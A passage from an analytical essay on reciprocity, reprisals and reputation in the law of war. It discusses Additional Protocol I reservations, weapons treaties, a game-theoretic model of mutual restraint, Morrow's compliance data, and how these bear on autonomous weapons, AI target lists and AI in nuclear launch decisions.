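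Some states dispute the ban on reprisals against enemy civilians. At the conference that drafted Additional Protocol I, 77 states voted for the article containing the ban, 16 abstained and only France voted against. The United Kingdom later joined the Protocol but reserved the right to take measures it would otherwise prohibit if an enemy makes "serious and deliberate attacks" on civilians. Britain would do so only after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government. Egypt, Germany and Italy declared that they would react to violations with all means that international law allows. Moir points out that these three declarations are circular, since international law may not allow reprisals against civilians.

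This ban is one reason the United States has not joined the Protocol. Abraham Sofaer, then the State Department's legal adviser, argued in 1987 that the ban would forbid the United States to reply in kind even if an enemy deliberately attacked friendly civilians. He thought giving up even the option of reprisal would remove a deterrent that protects civilians on all sides. But American military doctrine also warns that reprisals tend to strengthen enemy resistance and provoke counter-reprisals.

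For states outside the Protocol, and perhaps for Britain, whether reprisals against civilians are lawful depends on customary law. Moir thinks custom probably bans them, but that the ban probably doesn't bind Britain or the United States, which have consistently objected to it. The best evidence for the ban is that other states that doubted it have moved towards accepting it. Germany's military manuals now state the ban without qualification, France's 2022 manual says that civilians must never be the object of reprisals, and Egypt has told the International Court of Justice that the ban is customary. But France also told a UN legal body in 2022 that a related ban on reprisals against the environment was not yet custom. Moir also counts votes for a 2007 General Assembly resolution that condemned reprisals against civilians, which only the United States opposed. This is weaker evidence, because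 the resolution was about children's rights in general and states had many other reasons to vote as they did.

Even the ICRC's own publications differ on whether the law always prohibits reprisals against civilians. Its online casebook says such reprisals are "always prohibited". Its study of customary law, which Moir quotes, says it is difficult to conclude that this prohibition has become a customary rule, and equally difficult to say that a right to take these reprisals still exists.

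### Weapons treaties

Reciprocity lasted longer in the law on weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but not their possession. France, Britain, the Soviet Union and many others joined with reservations saying that the Protocol bound them only towards other parties, and would cease to bind them towards any enemy whose forces or allies violated it. Among these states, the ban amounted to a promise not to use these weapons first.

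The reservations gave a state much more freedom than the law of reprisal does. Once the enemy had used gas, the treaty no longer applied between the two states, so a state relying on its reservation did not have to warn the enemy, try other means first or stop when the enemy stopped. The reservations also gave governments a reason to keep stockpiles, since they needed gas to make a credible threat to reply with it.

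Later treaties removed this option. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, forbid possession and use in all circumstances. The CWC also bars reservations to its articles. France, Britain and Russia have since withdrawn their reservations to the 1925 Protocol.

States at war still find it hard to accept weapons bans that do not bind their enemies. In July 2025 Ukraine notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, which Russia has never joined. Ukraine could not rely on Article 60, because Russia could not breach a treaty it had not joined. Other parties objected that the mine treaty does not permit suspension. The treaty permits withdrawal, but a state that is at war when its notice period ends stays bound until the war is over.

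### Fair return and mutual recognition

Governments still talk about reciprocity even though the law has rejected it as a condition. Bryan Peeler, a political scientist, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025) that rules gain force from mutual expectations. In his account, the reformers who wrote the Geneva Conventions rejected specific reciprocity, which means answering a particular enemy's conduct in kind, but still needed diffuse reciprocity, the expectation that states in general will keep a rule over time. Peeler thinks the worst violations often come when one side decides that its enemies are the kind of people to whom it owes nothing.

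In the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026), Peeler adds what he calls strategic reciprocity, in which a state keeps the rules to protect its reputation, its alliances and its claims on behalf of soldiers the enemy later captures. After the attacks of September 2001, American politicians and officials who thought reciprocity mattered drew opposite conclusions from it. Some officials argued that terrorists who ignored the Geneva Conventions should not benefit from them. Senator John McCain, a former prisoner of war in Vietnam, replied that the United States should keep to the Conventions anyway, so that it could demand the same for Americans.

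Peeler is persuasive about how officials and soldiers talk, but uses "reciprocity" very broadly. If an army that behaves well in the hope of foreign approval is acting reciprocally, almost every motive for obeying the law fits the theory, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. The strongest examples are of specific reciprocity, such as the prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine, where each side can count the people it gets back.

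The ICRC calls it a "fallacy" that one party has to comply only if the other does, and says humanitarian law could not survive the "downward spiral" of reprisals that would follow. Each government judges its own case, so it tends to see its own violations as replies to the enemy's. Britain and Germany had both accepted the 1929 ban on reprisals against prisoners, but in October 1942 Germany put 1,370 British prisoners in chains because British raiders had tied up German captives. Britain chained as many German prisoners in return, and Germany then chained about three times as many.

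Peeler and the ICRC disagree mainly about practice. Peeler describes reciprocity as a motive for obeying the law and does not want to restore it as a legal condition, which is what the ICRC opposes. The ICRC need not deny that the motive exists. But if an officer teaches soldiers to treat prisoners well "because then the enemy will treat you well", they lose that reason when the enemy mistreats prisoners.

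Mutual recognition between persons does not have this weakness, and Brand (2023) uses it in *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war* to argue for a total ban on these weapons. Brand starts from Kant's principle that people must never be treated merely as means, and holds that the rules of distinction and proportionality rest on it. In Brand's view, such a moral duty has to bind everyone, whatever their role. A civilian can demand that a soldier not shoot, but must accept that the soldier could demand the same if their roles were reversed. Reversing the roles makes sense only between beings of the same basic kind, and a machine is not the same kind of being as a person, above all because it does not face death as a person does. Brand concludes that no autonomous weapon can ever take the soldier's place in this relationship.

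Brand's argument is meant to hold however good the technology becomes, unlike the earlier objection from critics such as Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow that machines cannot recognise the humanity of their targets. The roboticist Ronald Arkin could answer them that future machines might. But Brand's argument wrongly treats the weapon as the party that owes the duty. Humanitarian law puts the duty on the people who plan and launch an attack, and they can swap places with their victims as well as any rifleman can. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves also object that the argument would prohibit cruise missiles and long-range artillery. Brand replies that long-range artillery is not the main reason modern wars are less deadly, so banning it as well need not cause more deaths. That may be so, but Brand is then accepting a much broader ban than most governments or campaigners have asked for.

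Recognition explains well why an enemy's crimes don't cancel a state's duties. On Brand's account, a soldier owes restraint to the person being targeted, whose government cannot forfeit it for them.

### A hard case

Suppose state A lets software pick buildings to attack in state B's cities. Drones strike them without any human checking the targets, and several hundred civilians die. B's generals ask whether they may do the same.

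A did not break the law just by removing human control, since no treaty in force expressly requires a person to approve each attack. If A's drones had hit only tanks on a battlefield, B would have no violation to answer and could use similar drones in a similar way without special permission. A's probable violation was attacking without doing what was feasible to verify its targets, or using a weapon it could not reliably aim at military objectives. B has to establish such a violation before it can justify reprisals, and civilian deaths alone don't prove one.

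The law forbids nearly every state in B's position to reply in a way that would endanger civilians. Additional Protocol I prohibits reprisals against civilians, and Article 51(8) adds that one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians, including the duty to take precautions. B must therefore keep verifying targets even if A has stopped. Even a state with Britain's reservation would struggle to justify a reprisal, because the reservation applies only when the enemy's attacks are "serious and deliberate". A could blame a software error, and B would then need evidence that A had known of the error and carried on.

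A state that takes the American position has more freedom in theory to carry out reprisals, but the conditions for a lawful reprisal would be hard to meet here. B must keep the harm proportionate to A's violation, yet it cannot predict how many people its own unsupervised software will kill. B must also stop when A complies. But A could restore human control overnight without B noticing, and B would then be killing civilians to stop a practice A had already abandoned. B might infer from a drop in civilian deaths that something had changed, but only after further attacks.

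B can do a good deal against A's forces without resorting to reprisals. It may send autonomous drones against tanks, radars and troops as long as it can expect them to spare civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. B may not drop that protection in response to A's conduct. The Geneva Conventions expressly forbid reprisals against the wounded and prisoners. They are less explicit about soldiers who are surrendering but have not yet been captured. However, Common Article 3 forbids violence against people who have laid down their arms, and Moir argues that it sets a minimum for every armed conflict and leaves no room for reprisals. A's violation therefore adds little to what B may lawfully do to A's forces.

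The last possibility is that B's reply breaks only a weapons treaty. In this example, A and B have both joined a future ban on autonomous weapons, A has violated it, and B wants to send autonomous drones against A's warships far out at sea, with no civilians nearby. Reciprocity has its strongest legal case here. B could argue that A has committed a material breach, that B is specially affected, and that it may therefore suspend the ban between the two states. The Vienna Convention requires B to notify the other parties and normally to wait at least three months for objections, though the wait can be shorter in cases of special urgency. B would still be bound by the ban towards every other party, and customary rules would still protect A's shipwrecked sailors.

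A could answer that the ban protects human beings, so Article 60(5) rules out suspension. This argument is strong if the treaty bans weapons that target people, but weaker for a clause about attacks on unmanned radars. B might then call its attack a reprisal against a military objective. Moir's account leaves open such reprisals unless the treaty forbids the weapon under any circumstances.

A treaty's drafters could settle most of this in advance, because the treaty's own provisions on breaches override Article 60. An escape clause on the 1925 model would reassure states that fear being the only side to comply. But A and B could each accuse the other of secretly switching on an autonomous mode, and neither could easily disprove it, so the ban might collapse after the first accusation. An absolute ban would avoid that, but it would require states to stay bound while an enemy cheats. Any protocol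 to the CCW would already be closer to an absolute ban, because a party may leave on a year's notice, but if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the fighting is over.

B can also respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as protesting, expelling diplomats or cutting off trade that it has no duty to continue. None of the conditions for reprisals apply to these acts. B can also appeal to A's suppliers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Key Common Provisions and Protection of Civilians in the 2025 Commentary* explains that the ICRC reads the duty to "ensure respect" in common Article 1 as covering violations by others. On this reading, a state that provides A with weapons, training or intelligence must assess credible allegations against A and do what it reasonably can to end the violations, for instance by stopping deliveries.

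How far this duty goes is contested. The Lieber Institute article notes that Pictet wrote only that states "should" act on violations by others, and takes this as a sign that common Article 1 was originally modest. The minimum is clearer. In a 1986 case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that states may not encourage violations of common Article 3, as the ILA Reporter recounts. The case concerned a manual given to a rebel group, and some of the manual's advice would have violated that article. A state that supplied A with targeting software set to strike without checks might face a similar claim, if B could discover the settings.

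## When mutual restraint in war holds, and whether it could hold for military AI

The law forbids most retaliation in kind, but governments still expect it, and that expectation can keep both sides within the rules. Posner (2013), in *Human Rights, the Laws of War, and Reciprocity*, argues that reciprocity can make the laws of war self-enforcing, but not human rights treaties. A government that tortures prisoners of war has to worry that the enemy will torture its own captured soldiers, whereas no foreign government will respond to the torture of dissidents by torturing its own dissidents.

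Whether the fear that mutual restraint will collapse is enough to stop a state from cheating depends on how much the state would gain by cheating, how much it would lose if restraint collapsed, and how well its enemy can tell cheating from accidents. Game theorists study such situations as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice again and again.

### A model of restraint

Suppose two armies at war have both held back from using drones that choose human targets by themselves. Each month, each army decides whether to go on holding back. The decision depends on five quantities:

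- g, the gain from one month's violation
- L, the loss in each month after restraint has collapsed and both armies use the drones
- d, the weight a government puts on next month compared with this month, which is below 1 and falls if the government is impatient or expects the war to end soon
- p, the chance that the enemy detects a violation
- q, the chance that the enemy mistakes innocent conduct for a violation

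Assume that restraint ends for good as soon as the enemy believes it has seen a violation, rightly or wrongly. If a month of mutual restraint counts as zero, the condition for restraint follows in five steps:

1. After a collapse, a state loses L every month. Later months count for less, so the total is L + dL + d²L and so on, which adds up to L / (1 − d). Call this C.
2. Let V be the value of complying from now on. The state gets zero this month. Next month restraint survives with probability 1 − q and is again worth V, or it collapses and costs C. So V = d[(1 − q)V − qC].
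3. A state that violates once and then goes back to complying gets g now, but restraint survives with probability 1 − p. It can expect g + d[(1 − p)V − pC].
4. Complying is at least as good as violating if V is no smaller than the amount in step 3. This simplifies to g ≤ d(p − q)(V + C), where V + C is the difference between keeping restraint and losing it.
5. Solving step 2 for V shows that V + C equals L / (1 − d(1 − q)).

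Restraint therefore holds when

g ≤ d(p − q)L / (1 − d(1 − q))

Checking a single violation is enough, because if one violation does not pay, a series of them does not pay either.

With g = 1, L = 3 and d = 0.9, suppose the enemy detects one violation in ten and never raises a false alarm (p = 0.1, q = 0). The right side is then 2.7, which exceeds the gain of 1 from cheating, so restraint holds. If the enemy starts accepting weaker evidence, it might detect three violations in ten but also see a violation in one innocent month out of five (p = 0.3, q = 0.2). The right side then falls to about 0.96 and restraint fails, even though the enemy catches three times as many violations.

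In both cases cheating raises the risk of collapse by ten percentage points. But with q = 0.2, restraint lasts only five months on average even if the state never cheats, so the state has less to lose by cheating. With that many false alarms, the enemy would have to detect 48% of violations to deter cheating as strongly as it would by detecting 10% with no false alarms. If false alarms are as likely as true detections, the right side is zero, because a state that complies is punished as often as one that cheats. Distinguishing violations from errors can therefore matter more than detecting a larger share of violations.

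These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can measure g or L for a real army. The fall from 2.7 to 0.96 understates the problem, because it counts false alarms about only one of the two states. If the other state is equally likely to be falsely accused, the right side drops to about 0.51.

Permanent collapse is a harsh punishment, and a milder one has mixed effects. Suppose both armies use the drones for n months after an apparent violation and then return to restraint. The right side becomes d(p − q)L(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d + dq(1 − dⁿ)). With p = 0.1 and no false alarms, one month of punishment gives 0.27, far too little to deter a violation, and five months give 1.1, just enough.

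The milder punishment does less harm when it is triggered by mistake. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.05, permanent collapse and a five-month punishment both deter cheating, but a complying state expects to lose about 9.3 to false alarms under permanent collapse and 4.7 under the five-month rule. Armies can forgive if their detection is good enough that the milder punishment still deters cheating. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, they can't, because a five-month punishment lowers the right side further, from 0.96 to 0.64.

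Restraint also depends on how long both sides expect the war to last. With p = 0.1 and no false alarms, the threat of permanent collapse fails to sustain restraint once d drops below about 0.77. If d reflects only the chance that the war continues for another month, a d of 0.77 means both sides expect the war to last a little over four months.

*Modeling Minutia* (Morrow 2009) models a war as a series of battles, each of which moves one side a step closer to victory. Violating an agreement raises a side's chance of winning the next battle but makes the war more damaging to both sides. The threat of retaliation in the next battle alone can be enough to deter violations. This threat is least likely to work when one side is a single battle from winning, because a victor no longer has to fear retaliation. The stronger side is also more likely to break an agreement.

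Even if both governments want restraint, their soldiers have to practise it. In a separate model, Morrow pairs soldiers from the two armies at random, and each decides whether to break the rules without knowing what the other will do. Suppose one soldier in five would break them even against an enemy who never did. Suppose also that a soldier who keeps the rules while the other breaks them loses 1.2, and that each loses 1 if both break them. With these numbers, which are not Morrow's, there are two stable outcomes, one in which about 28% of soldiers commit violations and one in which all of them do. Which one occurs depends on what the soldiers expect. If they expect more than about 72% of the enemy to break the rules, even reluctant soldiers start doing so to protect themselves.

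During the Second World War, Japanese soldiers in the Pacific sometimes raised a white flag to lure Americans into the open and kill them, according to Morrow's draft chapters in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a collection of seminar papers from New York University. American troops began to ignore white flags and stopped taking Japanese prisoners, which endangered Japanese soldiers who really wanted to surrender.

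### Restraint in twentieth-century wars

James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, also tested these ideas using data on wars between states, from the Boxer Rebellion, which began in 1899, to the Gulf War of 1991. The first results appeared in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), and the full study in *Order within Anarchy* (2014).

Each case in the data is one state's treatment of one enemy on one issue, such as France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War. The nine issues are aerial bombing, armistices, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners of war, the wounded, and declarations of war. Morrow and Hyeran Jo, with research assistants, used histories and press reports to score the severity and frequency of each state's violations, each from 1 to 4. They also recorded whether the authorities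 had ordered the violations, how clearly illegal they were, and how good the evidence was.

The severity and frequency scores place each case at one of four levels. According to the IILJ draft, 41% of the 947 cases with usable evidence showed full compliance, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% noncompliance. "High compliance" includes even states that committed major violations, as long as these were infrequent. The figures leave out declarations of war, because a state can't reciprocate on that issue once the war has begun.

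The two sides in a war tended to behave alike. In 290 of 533 pairings of enemies on a given issue, both sides had the same level of compliance, and in only 38 did they differ by more than one level. Reciprocity would produce this pattern, but so would anything else that made a war brutal on both sides. In 135 of the 290 matches both sides complied fully, and each may have done so for reasons unrelated to the other's conduct.

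The effect of treaties appears only after statistical adjustment. When both sides had ratified the latest treaty on an issue, states complied fully in 42% of cases, compared with 39% in other cases. This comparison is uneven because some issues are much harder to regulate than others, and no treaty on aerial bombing ever came into force. After adjusting for such differences, Morrow finds that joint ratification makes states respond 25% to 160% more strongly to each other's conduct, depending on the comparison, and raises compliance slightly. Pairs in which only one side had ratified had the worst record.

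After one side first broke the rules on an issue, the estimated chance that the other side would break them too within five days was almost five in six. The data can't show whether these were deliberate replies. Retaliation seems to have stayed within the same issue. When a state mistreated prisoners, its enemy did not regularly respond by bombing more of its cities.

### Why gas was easier to control than violence against civilians

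Compliance depended more on the issue than on anything else in the study. It was best on chemical and biological weapons, which neither side used in 79 of 102 pairings. It was worst on the treatment of civilians, where at least one side committed violations in 88 of 90 pairings.

Morrow explains the ranking by how easily individual soldiers can commit violations. Soldiers can't release gas unless commanders issue it, but any armed soldier can rob or shoot a civilian. The enemy can therefore infer that a gas attack was almost certainly policy, whereas the murder of a family may have been policy or the act of one undisciplined platoon. A government that retaliates for the platoon's crime may start a spiral that neither side wanted. Civilians are also usually unable to retaliate themselves.

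Gas may also have been easier to restrain because g was small. The IILJ draft itself describes its battlefield advantage as fleeting. The coding also widens the gap in recorded compliance between chemical weapons and the treatment of civilians. When the researchers found no reports of chemical weapons, they recorded full compliance. When they had no evidence on civilians, they assumed that some soldiers had committed infrequent but major violations. Both assumptions are reasonable, since other scholars have searched hard for chemical attacks and few armies spare civilians completely.

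### Criticisms of the study

*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco 2006) examined interstate wars from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that states that had joined the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer civilians intentionally than other states did, even when both sides had joined. The number killed depended instead on whether killing civilians looked useful. States killed more of them in long wars, in wars of attrition or counterinsurgency, and when fighting for expansive aims.

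The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Valentino and colleagues looked only at the treatment of civilians, which is also where Morrow finds the worst compliance. Valentino's result is still more relevant to AI targeting, where the main concern is civilian deaths.

It is also hard to show that treaties cause restraint. In Morrow's theory, ratification works partly as a signal, because governments that intend to break a treaty tend not to ratify it. Two states that both ratify may therefore be ones that would have restrained themselves anyway. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's book, illustrates the theory with Germany in the Second World War. About 4% of western prisoners died in German camps, compared with 57% of Soviet prisoners, and the Soviet Union had not ratified the prisoner convention. But Nazi Germany also regarded Soviet soldiers as racially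 inferior and planned to starve much of their country, so Soviet ratification would probably not have saved them.

Chilton also finds it hard to follow how Morrow tests each hypothesis, and points out that ratification is weak evidence of a state's intentions now that every state has joined the Geneva Conventions. The data are also limited because each score sums up a state's conduct over a whole war, so nobody can use it to trace who provoked whom. A few scores rest on a single sentence in a history book. The researchers also counted accidents as violations, including the Soviet destruction of the National Museum in Budapest in 1956, which they accepted was unintended. This makes the data a poor test of whether governments can tell accidents from policy, which is crucial to the model.

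Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* avoids some of these problems by using a survey experiment to test whether public opinion creates pressure to obey the laws of war. It found qualified support for the idea that democracies may comply when they expect reciprocity. But survey answers may be a poor guide to what people would accept in a real war.

### Whether compliance helps states win

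If obeying the law helped a state win, g would be small or even negative, and restraint would need little enforcement. The draft paper *Fear, Hope, and War* (Belanger, 2014) tests this with Morrow and Jo's data on 222 cases of one state fighting another in 48 wars. States that complied more than their enemies tended to do better militarily and in the final political settlement, although honouring armistices seemed to hurt them. Belanger argues that decent treatment gives enemy soldiers a reason to surrender and neutral countries a reason to stay neutral.

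The World Wars drive much of this result. They supply 92 of the 222 cases and 52 of the 77 instances of the worst conduct, and without them a state's own compliance no longer has a statistically significant effect. Germany and Japan behaved terribly and lost, but their enemies also had far greater resources. Causation may also run the other way, since Morrow's data show that losing states comply less. The findings are reasonable evidence against the claim that law-abiding armies lose wars, but they are too weak to reassure a general whose drones are failing because the enemy jams their radio links.

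### Conditions for restraint

Based on the model and the historical record, reciprocal restraint seems most likely under four conditions, some better supported than others.

A clear rule is harder for a state to break while claiming to keep it. In 1899 several states, including Germany, agreed not to use projectiles that spread poisonous gas. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres and argued that this was allowed because cylinders are not projectiles. Britain and France responded with gas cylinders of their own, and in February 1916 France became the first to use gas shells. But Morrow was surprised to find that when both sides had ratified a treaty, legal clarity made little difference to how strongly they retaliated, perhaps because there were only ten legally disputed cases to compare. Posner, in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, adds that unclear rules can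 make cooperation break down but are difficult to make precise in advance.

Central control has the best support, because it matches the ranking of issues from chemical weapons down to civilians.

Similar capabilities matter because a state cannot credibly threaten to retaliate without the means to do so. Italy bombed Ethiopian civilians in 1935, when Ethiopia had hardly any aircraft, and Japan used poison gas from 1937 against China, which had no gas of its own. The IILJ draft examines 17 early and serious first violations that the statistical model had not predicted. In at least 11 of them, by its assessment, the violator stood to gain even if the victim retaliated. Overall military power had little effect on compliance, however, so the ability to retaliate in kind probably matters more than having the larger army.

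The argument that a long time horizon helps sustain restraint is supported mainly by theory. In nine cases, a state first committed serious violations after more than a year of war. If winning states break rules because they no longer fear retaliation, they should be common among these nine, but none was clearly winning at the time.

### Three possible rules for military AI

The table applies the four conditions to three rules that governments might adopt. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

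| Possible rule | Clear line | Central control of violations | Similar capabilities | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in nuclear launch decisions | Clear for the final order, unclear for warning and advice | Strong | Strong between the largest nuclear powers | Strong |
| No autonomous attacks on people | Fairly clear | Depends on who can switch the mode on | Often strong, because small drones are cheap | Weak once a war has begun |
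| Proportionate use of AI target lists | Unclear | Partial | Often weak | Weak |

Mutual restraint is most likely to hold for the nuclear rule. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Only a national leadership could hand that decision to software, so a low-ranking soldier couldn't break the rule on impulse. Nuclear powers also deal with each other for decades. With d = 0.99, a 1% chance of detection and no false alarms, the right side of the formula is almost 3, so even very poor detection can be enough to sustain restraint.

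But this result holds only if mistakes are rare. If a state is also wrong about its rival in 1% of innocent months, the right side falls to zero. Mistakes seem likely, because outsiders can see almost nothing of a nuclear command system. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system meant to guarantee retaliation if its leaders were killed, and the Western public learned of it only in the early 1990s. The wording is also a problem. A president who has ten minutes to act on an AI system's warning of incoming missiles still makes the decision, but the software may have largely determined it.

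Reciprocity is also unlikely to be the reason states follow this rule. Morrow shows that a threat to retaliate does not work if the state making it would rather not carry it out. If Russia automated its launch decisions, the United States would gain little by doing the same, because that would add a second way for a nuclear war to start by accident. Most leaders have a simpler reason to comply, since they want to make launch decisions themselves. The temptation to automate is greatest for a government that fears a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond.

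A ban on autonomous attacks on people resembles the ban on gas in some ways. It would prohibit a recognisable method, and a general staff could refuse to issue weapons capable of such attacks. Small drones are cheap enough that both sides in many wars would have them, so each could threaten to retaliate the same way. That retaliation would often be lawful, unlike a reprisal against civilians.

The resemblance ends when the difference between a permitted and a forbidden drone is a software setting. If a unit in the field can change the setting, the ban depends on the discipline of thousands of operators, as the protection of civilians does. The other side would then struggle to tell whether an attack was autonomous or remotely piloted, and whether a violation was policy or a unit's improvisation. Under pressure, it would probably suspect the worst. In the model, q would then be high, which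 undermines restraint even if p is also high.

The gain from cheating is also likely to be larger than it was with gas. Wind could blow gas back over the troops who released it, and masks soon reduced its effect. Autonomous drones are most valuable when jamming has stopped remotely piloted ones. A state could also repeat the kind of argument Germany made when it said that releasing gas from cylinders did not violate a ban on gas projectiles. It could claim that an operator who approved an attack on a patch of forest had chosen every person in it as a target.

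Proportionate use of AI target lists meets almost none of the conditions for mutual restraint. Two honest governments can disagree about whether the same strike was excessive. An army's headquarters controls the software, but many officers approve the targets, and an enemy can mistake their carelessness for policy. The victim often has no comparable system. Ethiopia at least knew what it would have needed to answer Italy's bombers. A state whose civilians die because of a bad target list has no equivalent reply except to kill civilians itself, and the law of reprisals forbids that for most states.

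Fast retaliation makes these problems worse. Even in unusually favourable conditions, outsiders needed more than a week to identify the missile that hit the school in Minab. In Morrow's data, once one side had committed a violation, the other usually committed its own first violation within five days. An army that retaliated that fast for an AI targeting error would usually do so before anyone had established that it was an error. Both sides could lower q by agreeing to wait for an explanation before they respond, but waiting would also give a deliberate violator more time to benefit.

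Governments could replace part of the proportionality rule with a more definite rule. For example, two enemies could exchange the coordinates of hospitals and schools and agree that their targeting software will exclude them. A strike on a listed hospital would still need an explanation, but neither side could claim not to have known what the building was. The agreement would not protect people in ordinary apartment blocks, where the hardest judgements about proportionality arise.

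Morrow's results on ratification also bear on the treaty talks in Geneva. Chilton infers from them that pressing reluctant states to ratify is a mistake, because a signature is informative only if states that don't mean to comply stay away. By this reasoning, a strict treaty among willing states would reveal more about who means to comply than a vague text that every party to the CCW can accept. But if Russia and the United States stay out, wars between a member and a non-member become likely, and in Morrow's data such wars had the worst record. A strict treaty might therefore work well between its members but do little in wars with non-members, where it matters most.

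### Conflicts with armed groups

Morrow's data leave out civil wars and insurgencies, which Chilton notes have become more common than wars between states. Reciprocity can work in such conflicts if each side holds something the other wants. In 1965 the Viet Cong executed three American prisoners and described the killings as retaliation for South Vietnam's execution of captured guerrillas. That year the United States and South Vietnam told the ICRC that they would apply the Geneva Conventions, and American forces then treated most captured Viet Cong fighters as prisoners of war, partly to protect captured Americans.

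Warring parties have less to offer each other in return for restraint in AI targeting. A government may have satellites, phone intercepts and software that produces hundreds of targets a day, while the group it is fighting has none of these and so can't threaten to misuse them in return. The group can threaten the government's civilians, but many groups attack civilians anyway, so the government may see little to gain from restraint. Valentino and colleagues found that states fighting counterinsurgencies kill significantly more civilians than states in most other wars, which suggests that the temptation to kill civilians is also greater in counterinsurgencies.

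Armed groups differ in how far ahead they look and how well they control their members. A movement that holds territory and hopes to govern has reason to think long term and can often discipline its fighters. A loose network that expects to be destroyed within months has little reason to keep any bargain. Armed groups can't join treaties, but they can make public commitments. Since 2000, the Swiss organisation Geneva Call has persuaded dozens of them to sign pledges, beginning with a ban on anti-personnel mines. A pledge not to use autonomous weapons against people could take the same form.

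Armed groups come closer to matching governments in autonomous drones than in any other area of military AI, because a workshop can build one from commercial parts and freely available image-recognition software. Each side would therefore have something to fear from the other. But in a war with several armed groups, a government hit by such a drone would first have to work out who launched it, and might punish a group that had kept its pledge of restraint.

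## Reputation as a reason to comply

A government that has nothing to fear from the armed group it is fighting may still worry about its reputation, meaning what others expect it to do based on its past conduct. Reciprocity is a response by the enemy, whereas a bad reputation can also change how allies and other states treat the government. For example, if its army shells a hospital, the enemy may shell one in return. An ally may also stop sharing satellite images with the army because it no longer trusts how the army will use them.

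A state's poor record can also lead courts to restrict its arms supplies. In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court ordered the Netherlands to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel because it saw a clear risk that Israel would use the aircraft in serious violations of humanitarian law in Gaza. The judges predicted Israel's future conduct partly from its past conduct, and did not need to know whether software had helped choose the targets. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that this assessment belonged to the government and gave it six weeks to reconsider the export licence.

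Before a violation costs a state anything in this way, four things have to happen:

1. Outsiders learn what the state did.
2. They judge that it was a violation.
3. They change their expectations of the state.
4. They act on those expectations in a way that hurts the state.

Suppose each step follows the one before it half the time. Then only one violation in sixteen harms the violator, so that harm must be more than sixteen times the gain to deter a violation.

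### Guzman's theory and its critics

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman has done the most to turn this idea into a theory. Thompson summarises the theory as three reasons for selfish states to obey international law: reciprocity, retaliation and reputation. *Reputation and International Law* (Guzman 2006) argues that a good reputation is valuable because it makes a state's promises credible, so other states offer more in return for them.

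In Guzman's model, observers compare what a state does with what they expected. They expect a state with a good reputation to keep a rule if doing so means giving up no more than some amount X, and a state with a bad reputation to keep it only up to a smaller amount Y. Suppose, for illustration, that X is 10 and Y is 4. If keeping a rule means giving up 7, a well-regarded state that breaks it surprises observers and loses reputation, while a badly regarded state that keeps it gains some. If keeping a rule means giving up only 2, observers expect both states to comply, so neither gets credit. In Guzman's example, Iceland would gain nothing by promising not to invade Lesotho. If keeping a rule means giving up 15, observers expect both states to break it, so neither loses reputation by doing so.

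The last result is a problem for humanitarian law, because its rules are hardest to follow when an army is desperate. Guzman accepts that other incentives outweigh the law more often in national security than in trade. The model also implies that a government can reduce the damage violations do to its reputation by teaching others to expect them. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, quotes Pete Hegseth promising "maximum lethality, not tepid legality" in September 2025. An army whose leaders talk like this has less of a reputation for restraint to lose.

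Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, object that a state has several reputations. They compare the state to a teenager who has done odd jobs for a neighbour for years and then botches a website. The neighbour won't hire the teenager to teach programming but will still hand over the house keys before a holiday. Likewise, other states should trust a violator less only on agreements that face similar pressures and that it values no more than the one it broke. If a state's army switches on a forbidden autonomous mode because the enemy is jamming its radio links, other states have reason to doubt that state's promises about other drones, but little reason to expect it to default on its loans.

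Guzman replies that if states have separate reputations in different fields, reputation still affects compliance, but unevenly. If only trade disputes affect a state's reputation in trade, each one affects it more. This is a reasonable answer for trade but less convincing for humanitarian law, because a state that wants few future agreements about targeting has little use for a good reputation in that field.

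Downs and Jones also distinguish reputation from sanctions. When governments cut off trade with a state that has massacred civilians, they usually do so to force it to stop, not because they expect it to cheat on trade. States lose nothing by lowering their opinion of another state, but sanctions also hurt the states that impose them, so fewer states will bother. Much of what people call reputational cost in war is probably pressure of this second kind. But reputation can matter in security even when no treaty is at stake. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* argues that governments can also treat violations of international law as a sign that a state is a threat.

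Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, points out that governments make the decisions, but the resulting reputation belongs to the state. A president with two years left in office may not care much about consequences that arrive in ten years. Observers also know that governments change. If they blamed detention at Guantánamo Bay on the Bush administration, the next president could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed the powers of the American presidency, repair would be much harder, but then no single president would have much reason to try. Brewster adds that without some way to measure reputational damage, a theorist can attribute any act of compliance to fear of it, and no evidence could prove the theorist wrong.

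Military AI worsens the problem Brewster identifies with changing governments, because an army can replace its targeting software much faster than voters can replace a government. After a scandal, the army can say that the faulty version is gone and that its past record no longer predicts anything. This may be true, but outsiders would struggle to check.

### A survey experiment in three countries

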